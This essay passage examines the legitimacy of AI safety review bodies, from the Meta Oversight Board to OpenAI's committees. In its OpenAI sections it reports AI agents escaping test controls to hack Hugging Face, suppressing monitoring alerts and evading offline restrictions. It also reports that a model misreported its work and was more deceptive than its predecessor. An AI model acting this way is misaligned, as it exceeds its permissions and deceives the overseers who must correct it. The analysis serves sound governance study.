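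The board's rulings on posts deserve compliance no less because its remit is limited, but they can't make Meta's policies legitimate, because the board never had the power to decide those policies. On policy, the board can claim a serious hearing and a public answer, and Meta still answers it. Turner also credits the board's guidance with more specific notices to users when Meta removes posts after a government report. Over a year, the rate at which Meta notified users rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. These figures come from Meta, and they concern a change it was willing to make.

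The remit has also widened somewhat. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the board agreed in the second half of 2025 to review how Meta disables entire accounts, which it had not done before, and that by June 2026 it was raising "due process concerns" about the practice. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs about Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, and about elections in Brazil and elsewhere. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal, while critics complained of suppression. A published finding on what went wrong would help to settle such a disagreement, but a statement only expresses concern and doesn't oblige Meta to act.

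### Should AI companies copy it?

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, argued in July 2026 that AI companies should set up a similar body. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation and for the industry to explore stronger ways of governing itself. Yoshino and Lemos agree that legislation is necessary but think it will always lag behind the technology, so some other institution has to act in the meantime.

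They propose an independent body that takes specific decisions and publishes its reasons. It would have irrevocable funding, a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Some of its decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would judge the company by standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but criticise it for operating "in near-total opacity".

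Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in the model's reputation, though they disclose it and call the board "far from perfect". The board also doesn't meet everything on their own list. The money already in its trust may be safe, but Meta could still have let it run out.

Timing is a more serious problem. The Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions Meta has already made, and if it finds a mistake, Meta can restore or delete the post. Yoshino and Lemos want accountability for AI before a catastrophe occurs. An appeals board is poorly suited to this because people whom a future model might harm don't yet know they have anything to appeal. Someone would have to bring the case on their behalf, or the board would need a duty to examine every major release.

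The financial stakes differ too. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas holding back a flagship model could cost a developer a large part of its revenue. Meta kept control of the policies that matter most to its business. Its acceptance of binding rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would accept binding rulings on releases.

Standards are also less settled. The board can adapt human rights law, which contains decades of argument about when a government may restrict speech. No equally developed body of law establishes how much additional risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Reviewers could still apply a standard that the company had committed to in advance, but only if it were precise enough to rule something out.

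The model fits better where an AI developer's decisions resemble Meta's. A company that closes a customer's account, or whose chatbot refuses to discuss a lawful subject, affects an identifiable person who can complain afterwards. Yoshino and Lemos cite a colleague's criticism that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. An outside adjudicator could help with both problems. For releases, a developer would do better to borrow the board's practice of publishing its reasons, and the requirement that the company respond publicly, than its system of appeals.

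### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

Good procedures don't help if people skip them, as Microsoft may have done in 2022. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose processes the companies established in 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold would trigger a review before its first release or its use in a downstream product. The companies had reviewed several advanced models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

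Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said the company's safety procedures, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he described how Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he was told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

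Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, initially denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

Other reports support parts of Kokotajlo's account. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, months before it alarmed a New York Times columnist by declaring its love for him. This suggests that a test took place but doesn't show which model it used. Semafor reported that early testers had complained about the chatbot, but also quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release.

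The test later became part of a dispute over whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had kept his board informed. The directors dismissed him in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, and he returned within days. Windows Central relayed a report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India and that Altman had not shared the news, which OpenAI's lead counsel disputed. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. She said doubts had grown about whether OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised meaningful oversight of the for-profit business. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures, including another former director, Helen Toner, to attack Altman's credibility. The former directors' accounts are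 relevant, but they come from one side of a bitter conflict.

If the Indian test did use GPT-4, the companies' rule probably required a review first, since putting a model into a search engine that people use is deployment on any natural reading. Someone at Microsoft might have argued that a small trial is not a release. A mandate has to settle such questions in advance, because teams under pressure tend to choose the reading that lets them continue.

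The board's alleged inaction would be worse than the missed approval. In any large organisation, people sometimes skip a step by mistake, and a body can respond by stopping the rollout or at least finding out what happened. If it does nothing, staff will learn that they can ignore it. A dated public record of what the board had reviewed would also have let outsiders check the two companies' claims without relying on either.

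### Review boards in practice

Evidence about how internal review boards usually work is scarce because companies seldom describe them. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight in industry and the rest in universities, government and nonprofits. The researchers contacted 35 people through conferences, social media and referrals, and held the interviews between July and September 2023. They chose practitioners over executives because executives might know a policy without having experienced it, and they kept participants and organisations anonymous.

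Eight of the 17, including everyone from the health and finance sectors, reported a committee that reviewed algorithms. Hadley and colleagues call all of these committees algorithm review boards, though none officially had that name.

| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | No decision power | Not specified |
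| Technology | Documentation | No decision power | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews and their outcomes |
| Health | Projects in development, on request | No decision power | Not specified |
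| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Absence of public failures |

Five of the eight boards could make decisions, a larger share than the bodies around AI developers would suggest. Banks already had officers who checked financial models before use, and they extended this practice to AI. The board at the only technology company in the group read documentation but made no decisions. One board reviewed projects only when developers asked, so a team with something to hide could avoid review by not asking.

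The measures of success are weak. Four boards had none that interviewees could name, and most of the others counted activity. One relied on the absence of public failures, which may only reflect luck. The descriptions of who took part include privacy officers, clinicians and statisticians, but no patients or customers. Organisations seem to leave out a hearing for those affected more readily than any other component.

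The interviewees thought that support from leadership and a connection to existing regulatory processes mattered most for success, and that the conflict with profit was the greatest obstacle. Seven of those without a board considered one promising, including three in technology. Hadley and colleagues conclude that such boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their evidence comes from interviews with 17 practitioners, most of whom were probably sympathetic to the idea. They did not compare how algorithms performed with and without a board, and did not set out to study developers of the most advanced models.

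### What AI developers put in writing

For those developers, the best evidence comes from published safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

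The median score for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had committed to on each criterion. This hypothetical company would score 75 percent on governance and 54 percent overall. The gap between it and the typical company was widest on governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries but must still invent many of the methods for analysing AI risk. If so, most developers could improve their procedures considerably without waiting for advances in research.

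The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the company's rules.

Vague wording weakened the frameworks as standards. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who could veto a decision. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. If a company can weaken its commitments without explaining why, it can in effect change the standard its reviewers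 apply whenever it wants.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a document contained a commitment, not how well the company carried it out. A careful developer with a thin document would therefore score worse than a careless one with a thorough document. Some of the scoring also relied on judgement, and the comparison with aviation is demanding for such a young industry. The scores are still informative about procedure, since outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down.

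### A committee that everyone ignores

A hypothetical committee at an AI developer has all seven components. Before each release, it invites evidence from employees, customers, security researchers and anyone else who is worried. Its members have nothing to gain from the outcome. It applies the same written standard every time, publishes its reasoning and reopens a case when someone finds an error. The company still releases each model on the planned date, whatever the committee has found, and never replies to its findings.

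The committee still has a right to be heeded, and the executives are at fault for never answering it. They could have rejected its advice often and still taken it seriously, if they had explained why. The committee's work may still be useful, since a journalist or a regulator could act on its reports. But a security researcher who spent a week preparing evidence for the committee has had a fair hearing from people who could not use what she told them, and after a few releases it would be sensible for her to stop coming.

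Choe's "enforcement objection" applies to this committee. A good argument for recycling can convince people that they ought to recycle without getting them to do it, and a collection service or a fine more often changes their behaviour. Choe thinks a theory of legitimacy should supply the means of enforcement as well as the justification, and expects procedural rules to provide much of the enforcement. The ignored committee's rules provide none, because they govern only its own conduct. It would need a rule that binds the executives, such as a requirement to wait for its findings, and someone able to enforce that rule.

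If the company always obeys the committee but the written standard permits far too much risk, the committee can hold fair hearings, treat every case the same way, and still keep approving models that it ought to stop. Procedure alone can't give the committee the power to act on its findings or ensure that those findings are sound.

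## Substantive legitimacy: what a body achieves

Substantive legitimacy depends on what a body achieves and whether that fits the values of those affected. What it achieves is largely a matter of fact, such as whether a review board reduced the number of cyberattacks carried out with the company's models. Whether the reduction justified its downsides depends on what people care about.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if power over AI is widely distributed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they compared safeguards for AI to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws: "The goal wasn't to stop people from driving." A review board with this outlook would approve a model once safeguards made its widespread use tolerable. A hospital administrator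 might accept the board's forecast of how many attacks will follow and still object, because her hospital could be a target and she would rather wait. A more accurate forecast would not resolve her objection. Another board might share her values and still achieve nothing because its tests miss the danger.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization that gives results a large role. They wanted the standard to be less demanding than justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone supported only institutions that met their own ideal, they would all lose the benefits of cooperation. Similarly, two engineers may both prefer a safety committee to none, even if one finds it too strict and the other too lenient.

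The first condition in their standard is the ongoing consent of democratic states, which has no direct counterpart inside a company. The other conditions can apply to a developer's safety committee.

Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights, such as the right to physical security. A safety committee would fail this test if it repeatedly approved models that it knew would expose people to grave violence, but not if it made one bad decision. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. For example, a committee is not responsible for every job that AI eliminates just because it has excellent tests for biological risk.

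Comparative benefit means that an institution must provide something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. A safety committee may be better than nothing and still do worse than a competent government regulator. Its legitimacy could decline when a government creates such a regulator, even if the committee works as well as before. Buchanan and Keohane think people may conclude that an institution's leaders are incompetent or not serious about its purpose if it keeps refusing improvements within its reach, though they don't require it to be as efficient as possible.

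Institutional integrity requires an institution's actions to roughly match the procedures and goals it announces. Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failure is the United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and critics charged that UN officials had not followed their own procedures for accountability. Another example is the International Monetary Fund, which relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A safety committee would show the same fault if it applied its thresholds strictly to small research models but not to the flagship product.

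In extraordinary circumstances, Buchanan and Keohane would accept an institution that fails one condition, if no workable alternative exists, the situation without the institution would be bad enough, and the institution is able and willing to correct the flaw.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to explain its more consequential policies in public and supply the information people need to evaluate the institution. Critics whose interests are not too close to the institution's must then check that information and put it into a usable form. If an institution persistently refuses to cooperate, this justifies presuming that it is illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably suspect the car is bad if the seller won't let a mechanic examine it.

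This requirement makes the standard easier to apply. A journalist can't easily find out whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee catches dangerous models, but she can ask how many it has reviewed and sent back, and see whether anyone answers. The presumption in favour of openness is strong, but a committee could rebut it for details that would help an attacker. Rebutting it for a count of the committee's decisions would be much harder.

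Outside criticism can also deter misconduct. Evaluators, former employees, security firms and journalists may each know a small part of what happens inside a developer. Its managers can't predict when someone will put the parts together, so they have a reason to avoid conduct they couldn't defend.

OpenAI moved partway towards meeting the requirement in November 2026, when it admitted its four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the materials that assessors may see include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training, depending on what they are evaluating. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

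OpenAI keeps some control over what the public learns. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had said he would grant.

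The assessors examining OpenAI must leave some things out of their report, but they can say that something is missing, which is a real improvement on having no inspection. However, they are examining the company's models and safeguards, not its committees. If they find that the monitoring works well, the engineers who built it will deserve credit, but the public still won't know whether the Safety and Security Committee contributed anything.

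### Disagreement that information can't settle

In a conference paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Schaffer (2010) criticises Buchanan and Keohane for treating institutions mainly as devices for delivering benefits that everyone wants, which he calls a managerial, technical understanding of politics. He argues that powerful states shaping institutions to suit themselves is a normal part of how institutions come about, and that Buchanan and Keohane treat it as an anomaly. His criticism applies with some force to AI developers. OpenAI wrote the definition of severe harm that its reviewers use, so a reviewer who manages risk efficiently is managing the risks that OpenAI chose to count.

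Schaffer also argues that Buchanan and Keohane mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge, and so propose more information as the solution. Two people who know everything about a model's abilities can still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a slightly higher chance of a biological attack, and publishing more test results would not resolve that.

Buchanan and Keohane's essay contains a good reply. They treat missing facts and moral disagreement as separate problems, and they don't claim that information will make the disagreement disappear. They want people to be able to challenge an institution's goals, including its choice of who may judge it, without relying on the institution's own account. The people who disagree about medical research would still need the test results to tell whether they disagreed about values or about what the model can do.

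The reply is partly persuasive, but somebody still has to decide after the debate. Buchanan and Keohane expect civil society to supply the criticism and national legislatures to impose most of the penalties. A critic of OpenAI's risk standard can publish an excellent argument, but OpenAI's leadership can keep the standard unless the board intervenes or the law requires a change.

Schaffer suggests treating the conditions as a list of separate values that often conflict and have no common scale. Suppose one safety committee prevents more harm than another but publishes almost nothing. No formula determines how much openness the prevented harm is worth, so people have to use their judgement. They should also ask to whom the committee owes a justification. Buchanan and Keohane partly concede this when they describe trade-offs between comparative benefit and their other conditions as the most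 difficult issues. Their list is still useful for finding a committee's faults, but it shouldn't be turned into a single score.

### How much a clean record proves

Companies and their critics both cite results, but severe failures are so rare that results are hard to interpret. In an invented example, each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a severe failure without review and a 0.5 percent chance with effective review. These chances stay the same across releases, and one failure doesn't make another more likely.

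If review has no effect, the chance of 100 releases without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If review is effective, the chance is 0.995^100, or about 61 percent.

| Severe failures in 100 releases | Chance if review has no effect | Chance if review is effective | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% | Effective review, by a factor of 1.7 |
| Exactly one | 37% | 30% | No effect, by a factor of 1.2 |
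| Two or more | 26% | 9% | No effect, by a factor of 2.9 |

Someone who gave the review a 50 percent chance of being effective should raise this to only about 62 percent after 100 clean releases. A clean record would have to cover about 457 releases to favour effective review by a factor of ten, and even an effective committee would have only about a 10 percent chance of getting that far without a failure. One failure in 100 releases is also weak evidence either way, so critics go too far when they treat a single disaster as proof that a committee is useless.

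A committee's real safety record is hard to interpret. New models are more capable than old ones, so the chance of failure changes, and success with last year's models may be weak evidence about next year's. Nobody can observe the harm that a committee prevents. A committee that approved nothing would have a perfect safety record, so a fair assessment must also count the useful products that it blocked without good reason.

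Near misses are more frequent and therefore more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a minor incident follows 10 percent of releases without review and 5 percent with effective review. Five incidents in 100 releases would then be about five times as likely with effective review as without review. However, reported incidents also fall when staff become afraid to report them. A committee can use near misses as evidence of its success only if outsiders have reason to believe that staff are still reporting them.

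### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned is the sort of result a safety body exists to produce. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", a tendency to give up on difficult tasks. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes tests in which the model carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* also cites the Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

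OpenAI confirmed the decision, but the news reports don't establish who at the company made it. The Associated Press (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Mint says its safety team found the problems. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision to the press. These three reports and one by CBS News don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee or the board. In November, OpenAI described how the advisory group may review such judgments, but it was describing its general procedure. Under the company's 2025 rules, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, so one of them probably made it, perhaps on the group's recommendation.

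In its *update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI stated that the Safety and Security Committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1. The statement at least puts their involvement on record, though it doesn't show whether they changed anything. OpenAI could have published a similar sentence about GPT-6.1 Astra with little difficulty and without giving away secrets.

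The decision therefore shows that somebody at OpenAI could stop a flagship release, but not that a review body could. Executives may also have had other reasons for caution. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

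On the evidence OpenAI gave, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks right. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for the decision and notes its commercial drawbacks: the announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. It is less clear how much harm the decision prevented. The existing GPT-6 Astra remained on the market, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also plans to build later versions from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, and their quality will be better evidence of what the delay achieved.

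Jackson's main argument is that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide whether its model was safe enough for the public. He considers it negligent to rely on any private company for that judgment, since each has a financial incentive to release its models. He wants governments to be able to assess models and make that decision.

One objection to Jackson is that companies often choose not to sell a product and need nobody's permission. Withholding a model may disappoint customers, but it doesn't expose strangers to a new danger, as releasing one can. A company therefore needs a much weaker claim to legitimacy to withhold a model than to release it. This answers Jackson's concern about GPT-6.1 Astra but not his wider worry, because the same people could have decided to release the model, and the public would have had no more say.

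### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's oversight failed in July 2026, when agents running on two models under test escaped and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI already had both the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee at the time.

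California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. If he is right, OpenAI failed to do what it had promised, which Buchanan and Keohane would count against an institution's integrity. No court has ruled on the allegations.

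OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the steps it has taken since July. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists these as publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. The reply has some support, because Anthropic, which has a different governance structure, disclosed in July that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's committees were probably not the only cause, then, but each company also has reason to test more cautiously when the whole industry shares the problem.

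The press accounts don't establish what the committees knew, so it is unclear what the incident shows about them. Perhaps nobody asked them about the test environment, in which case the fault was in the scope of their review. They may have examined the environment and wrongly thought it secure, which would be a failure of judgement. Or they may have objected and been overruled, in which case the problem was their lack of power. A company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know which of these happened, because better tests would not help if nobody consulted the reviewers.

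Some evidence suggests a gap in coverage. OpenAI's 2025 procedure focused on releases to customers, but the agents escaped during testing. OpenAI's November description of the process also covers research. Such a gap would partly excuse the advisory group, but it is a weaker excuse for the Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation described in September as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". If the committee's remit was equally broad in July, it included test environments. The committee belongs to the board of the foundation, which is one of the defendants in California's lawsuit.

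A single failure is weak evidence, but California's complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That many incidents would tell us more than a single disaster would if we knew how many tests OpenAI had run and how serious each incident was. The total does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so punishing OpenAI for the number alone would give other developers a reason to search less.

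The company's response improved in at least one later case. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. This compares well with an attack lasting days, although the September incident involved one agent and was much less serious. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A review body that relies on those alerts could overestimate its record.

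Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to bring them bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Their account is disputed, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. If it is accurate, future reports of near misses will be less reliable, and a drop in reports will no longer be good evidence that safety has improved.

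### A secret committee with a perfect record

Over ten years, a hypothetical committee inside an AI developer has stopped every model that would have caused severe harm and has never held back a safe one. The executives always obey it. Nobody else knows who its members are, what standard they apply or why they decide as they do.

There is a serious case for accepting this committee's authority. The people it has saved have good reason to be glad it exists. If the developer replaced it with an open committee that made one fatal mistake, people would die for the sake of a better process. Hearings and published reasons are valuable largely because they help catch errors, and this committee doesn't make any. Buchanan and Keohane also accept that a body that protects basic human rights can be legitimate despite a serious flaw if the alternatives are worse.

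Nobody in the story can know that the record is perfect. The public sees only ten years without a disaster, which could be luck. The executives know which models the committee stopped, but not what those models would have done. The committee's members can't be certain either.

Even if an infallible observer confirmed that the committee's record was perfect, people could still dispute what "perfect" means. A model might speed up a cure for a common cancer but carry a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Whether the committee was right to stop it depends on how much weight the cure and the risk deserve, and the committee never asked the patients or anyone else. The record also covers only past decisions by past members about past models. If the committee's judgement deteriorates, outsiders won't find out until something goes wrong. Buchanan and Keohane argue that better public discussion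 can correct the harms of too much openness, but that the public has no democratic way to respond to secret decisions by officials who don't answer to it.

The executives should still follow the committee's advice if they have good evidence that it has been reliable, because that record gives them a reason to believe the committee. But it doesn't give the committee a right to decide how much danger strangers should accept.

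In an emergency, good results may be enough to make a body legitimate for a time. If the only alternative were to release models with no review, even outsiders would have reason to support the secret committee. But Buchanan and Keohane's exception requires a flawed institution to be willing to correct itself. The committee would meet this requirement if it published its standard and past decisions as soon as it safely could, but not if it stayed secret merely because openness was inconvenient, however good its decisions had been.

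## When a body seems more legitimate than it is

Outsiders can think too highly of a review body or not highly enough. If a company announces a council of well-known professors, readers may assume the council can stop a dangerous product even though executives are free to ignore it. But if a board privately talks managers out of a harmful product, the public never hears about it and gives the board no credit. A board that publishes its own errors can also look worse than one that hides them.

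People who overrate a board may stop checking the company. If people underrate a board, able candidates won't want to join and executives can ignore it without embarrassment.

### How one sentence changes confidence

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested what raises people's confidence in bodies they know little about. They surveyed about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States between September and November 2016. The survey covered the United Nations' work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A randomly chosen control group rated its confidence in an international organisation from 0 to 10. The other respondents first read one favourable sentence about the organisation, drawn at random from six.

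| What respondents read (shortened, as worded for military conflict) | Type of claim | Average rise in confidence, all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| UN actions strengthen democracy in the affected countries | Results | 0.53 |
| The UN responds on time | Procedure | 0.46 |
| The UN holds its meetings in public | Procedure | 0.43 |
| UN interventions benefit everyone equally | Results | 0.38 |
| UN actions are effective | Results | 0.37 |
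| All countries have an equal say | Procedure | 0.26 |

The largest rise is about as big as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF in the control group. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. But claims about procedure and claims about results both had an effect, and neither effect was clearly larger.

The organisations were the same for every group, and the sentences about them were hypothetical and came with no evidence. Barnett and Finnemore's account of the elections in Bosnia gives some reason to doubt that UN actions on military conflict strengthen democracy, yet reading this claim raised confidence in the UN's work on conflict by 0.47 points. A company can probably win people's confidence by describing its review board favourably, whether or not the description is accurate.

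Five of the six sentences made a statistically significant difference to confidence in the IMF, compared with two for military conflict and none for climate change. People may respond more to new information about organisations they know less well, which is one explanation Dellmuth and colleagues consider. If so, a review board that few people have heard of would be especially easy to overrate. But the IMF also has more authority than the UN's climate body, and people may judge a powerful organisation by more standards.

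Confidence is an imperfect measure of perceived legitimacy, because it is closer to trust. The survey also measured confidence immediately after giving people a single sentence, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Dellmuth and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in real life, where people hear the same claims repeatedly. But in real life people also hear from critics.

### Whether people like the decision

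Respondents in that survey never saw a decision they could agree or disagree with. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed people decisions as well as decision-makers. They chose nine Facebook posts that might have broken the company's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, and that had divided opinion in a preliminary survey. Each of 93 American Facebook users then saw four posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up.

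The researchers picked these decisions at random and attributed one each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented. For each decision, they answered five questions, such as whether the decision-maker could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers combined the answers into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

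Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, although Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best because juries are independent and democratic. Expert panels also scored one point higher than contractors, but that difference could be due to chance.

Agreement with the decision mattered much more. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points. One step on the five-point agreement scale raised it by about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing an algorithm with a panel of experts.

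Participants also paid little attention to independence, though it ought to matter a great deal. Of the 25 who thought experts the most impartial, six mentioned their training and only two mentioned their independence from Facebook. The researchers had told participants little about how Facebook chose the experts or what the experts knew. One participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?", but most seem to have given the panel credit without knowing.

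The study was small, and its participants were more educated than the American public. Pan and colleagues chose divisive posts, which probably made agreement with the decision matter more than it would for routine ones. One of the five questions asked how satisfied participants were with the handling of the decision, which overlaps with whether they agreed with it. But the results were similar when the researchers analysed each question separately.

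An institution with a long record can survive unpopular decisions because it has built up goodwill, which a new review board lacks. Pan and colleagues cite research that found no measurable fall in the US Supreme Court's standing after it settled the disputed 2000 presidential election.

Neither experiment studied an AI developer's own board. People can read a Facebook post and judge it themselves, but they can't test an unreleased model, so they might rely more on who made the decision. Even so, praise for a popular decision is weak evidence that people accept a board's authority. Better evidence would come from asking people who disliked a decision whether the board had a right to make it.

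### The ethics washing argument

If a favourable description and the word "expert" are enough to win confidence, a company has little reason to give its board real power. Critics call the result ethics washing. Ben Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines it as adopting the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation, without a commitment to behave ethically. Applied to review bodies, the argument has three premises:

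1. An advisory body costs a company little.
2. The public can't see how much influence the body has.
3. The body's existence calms demands for law.

A body with real power would cost a company more than a weak one, because it might block a profitable product. Since the public couldn't tell the two apart, companies gain most by creating weak bodies.

Most advisory boards cost a large company very little, even if it pays a dozen experts well to meet a few times a year. Their influence is often hard to see. OpenAI, for example, hasn't made clear whether any of its review bodies had a part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can't always hide a board's weakness, since members may publish reports or resign.

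The claim that these bodies reduce demands for laws is harder to establish. Dellmuth and colleagues' experiment makes part of it plausible, because favourable descriptions raise confidence. But people can have confidence in a board and still want a law. To test the claim, researchers could tell some people about a company's board and compare their support for regulation with that of people who hadn't heard of it.

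Even if all three premises are true, they show only that companies have a motive to create weak bodies, not that any particular company acted on it. The motive would weaken if customers and legislators learned to ask whether a board can stop a release.

Some critics reject all corporate talk of ethics. The human rights expert Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". The crudest version of this view is that companies offer ethics instead of law, so any ethics board is a sham.

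The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2021), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this kind of dismissal "ethics bashing". She also criticizes the companies, writing that they hire philosophers who have little power over policy, choose employees who won't question the status quo, and treat ethics as a way to manage financial and reputational risks. She concludes that corporate ethics efforts are largely wrong.

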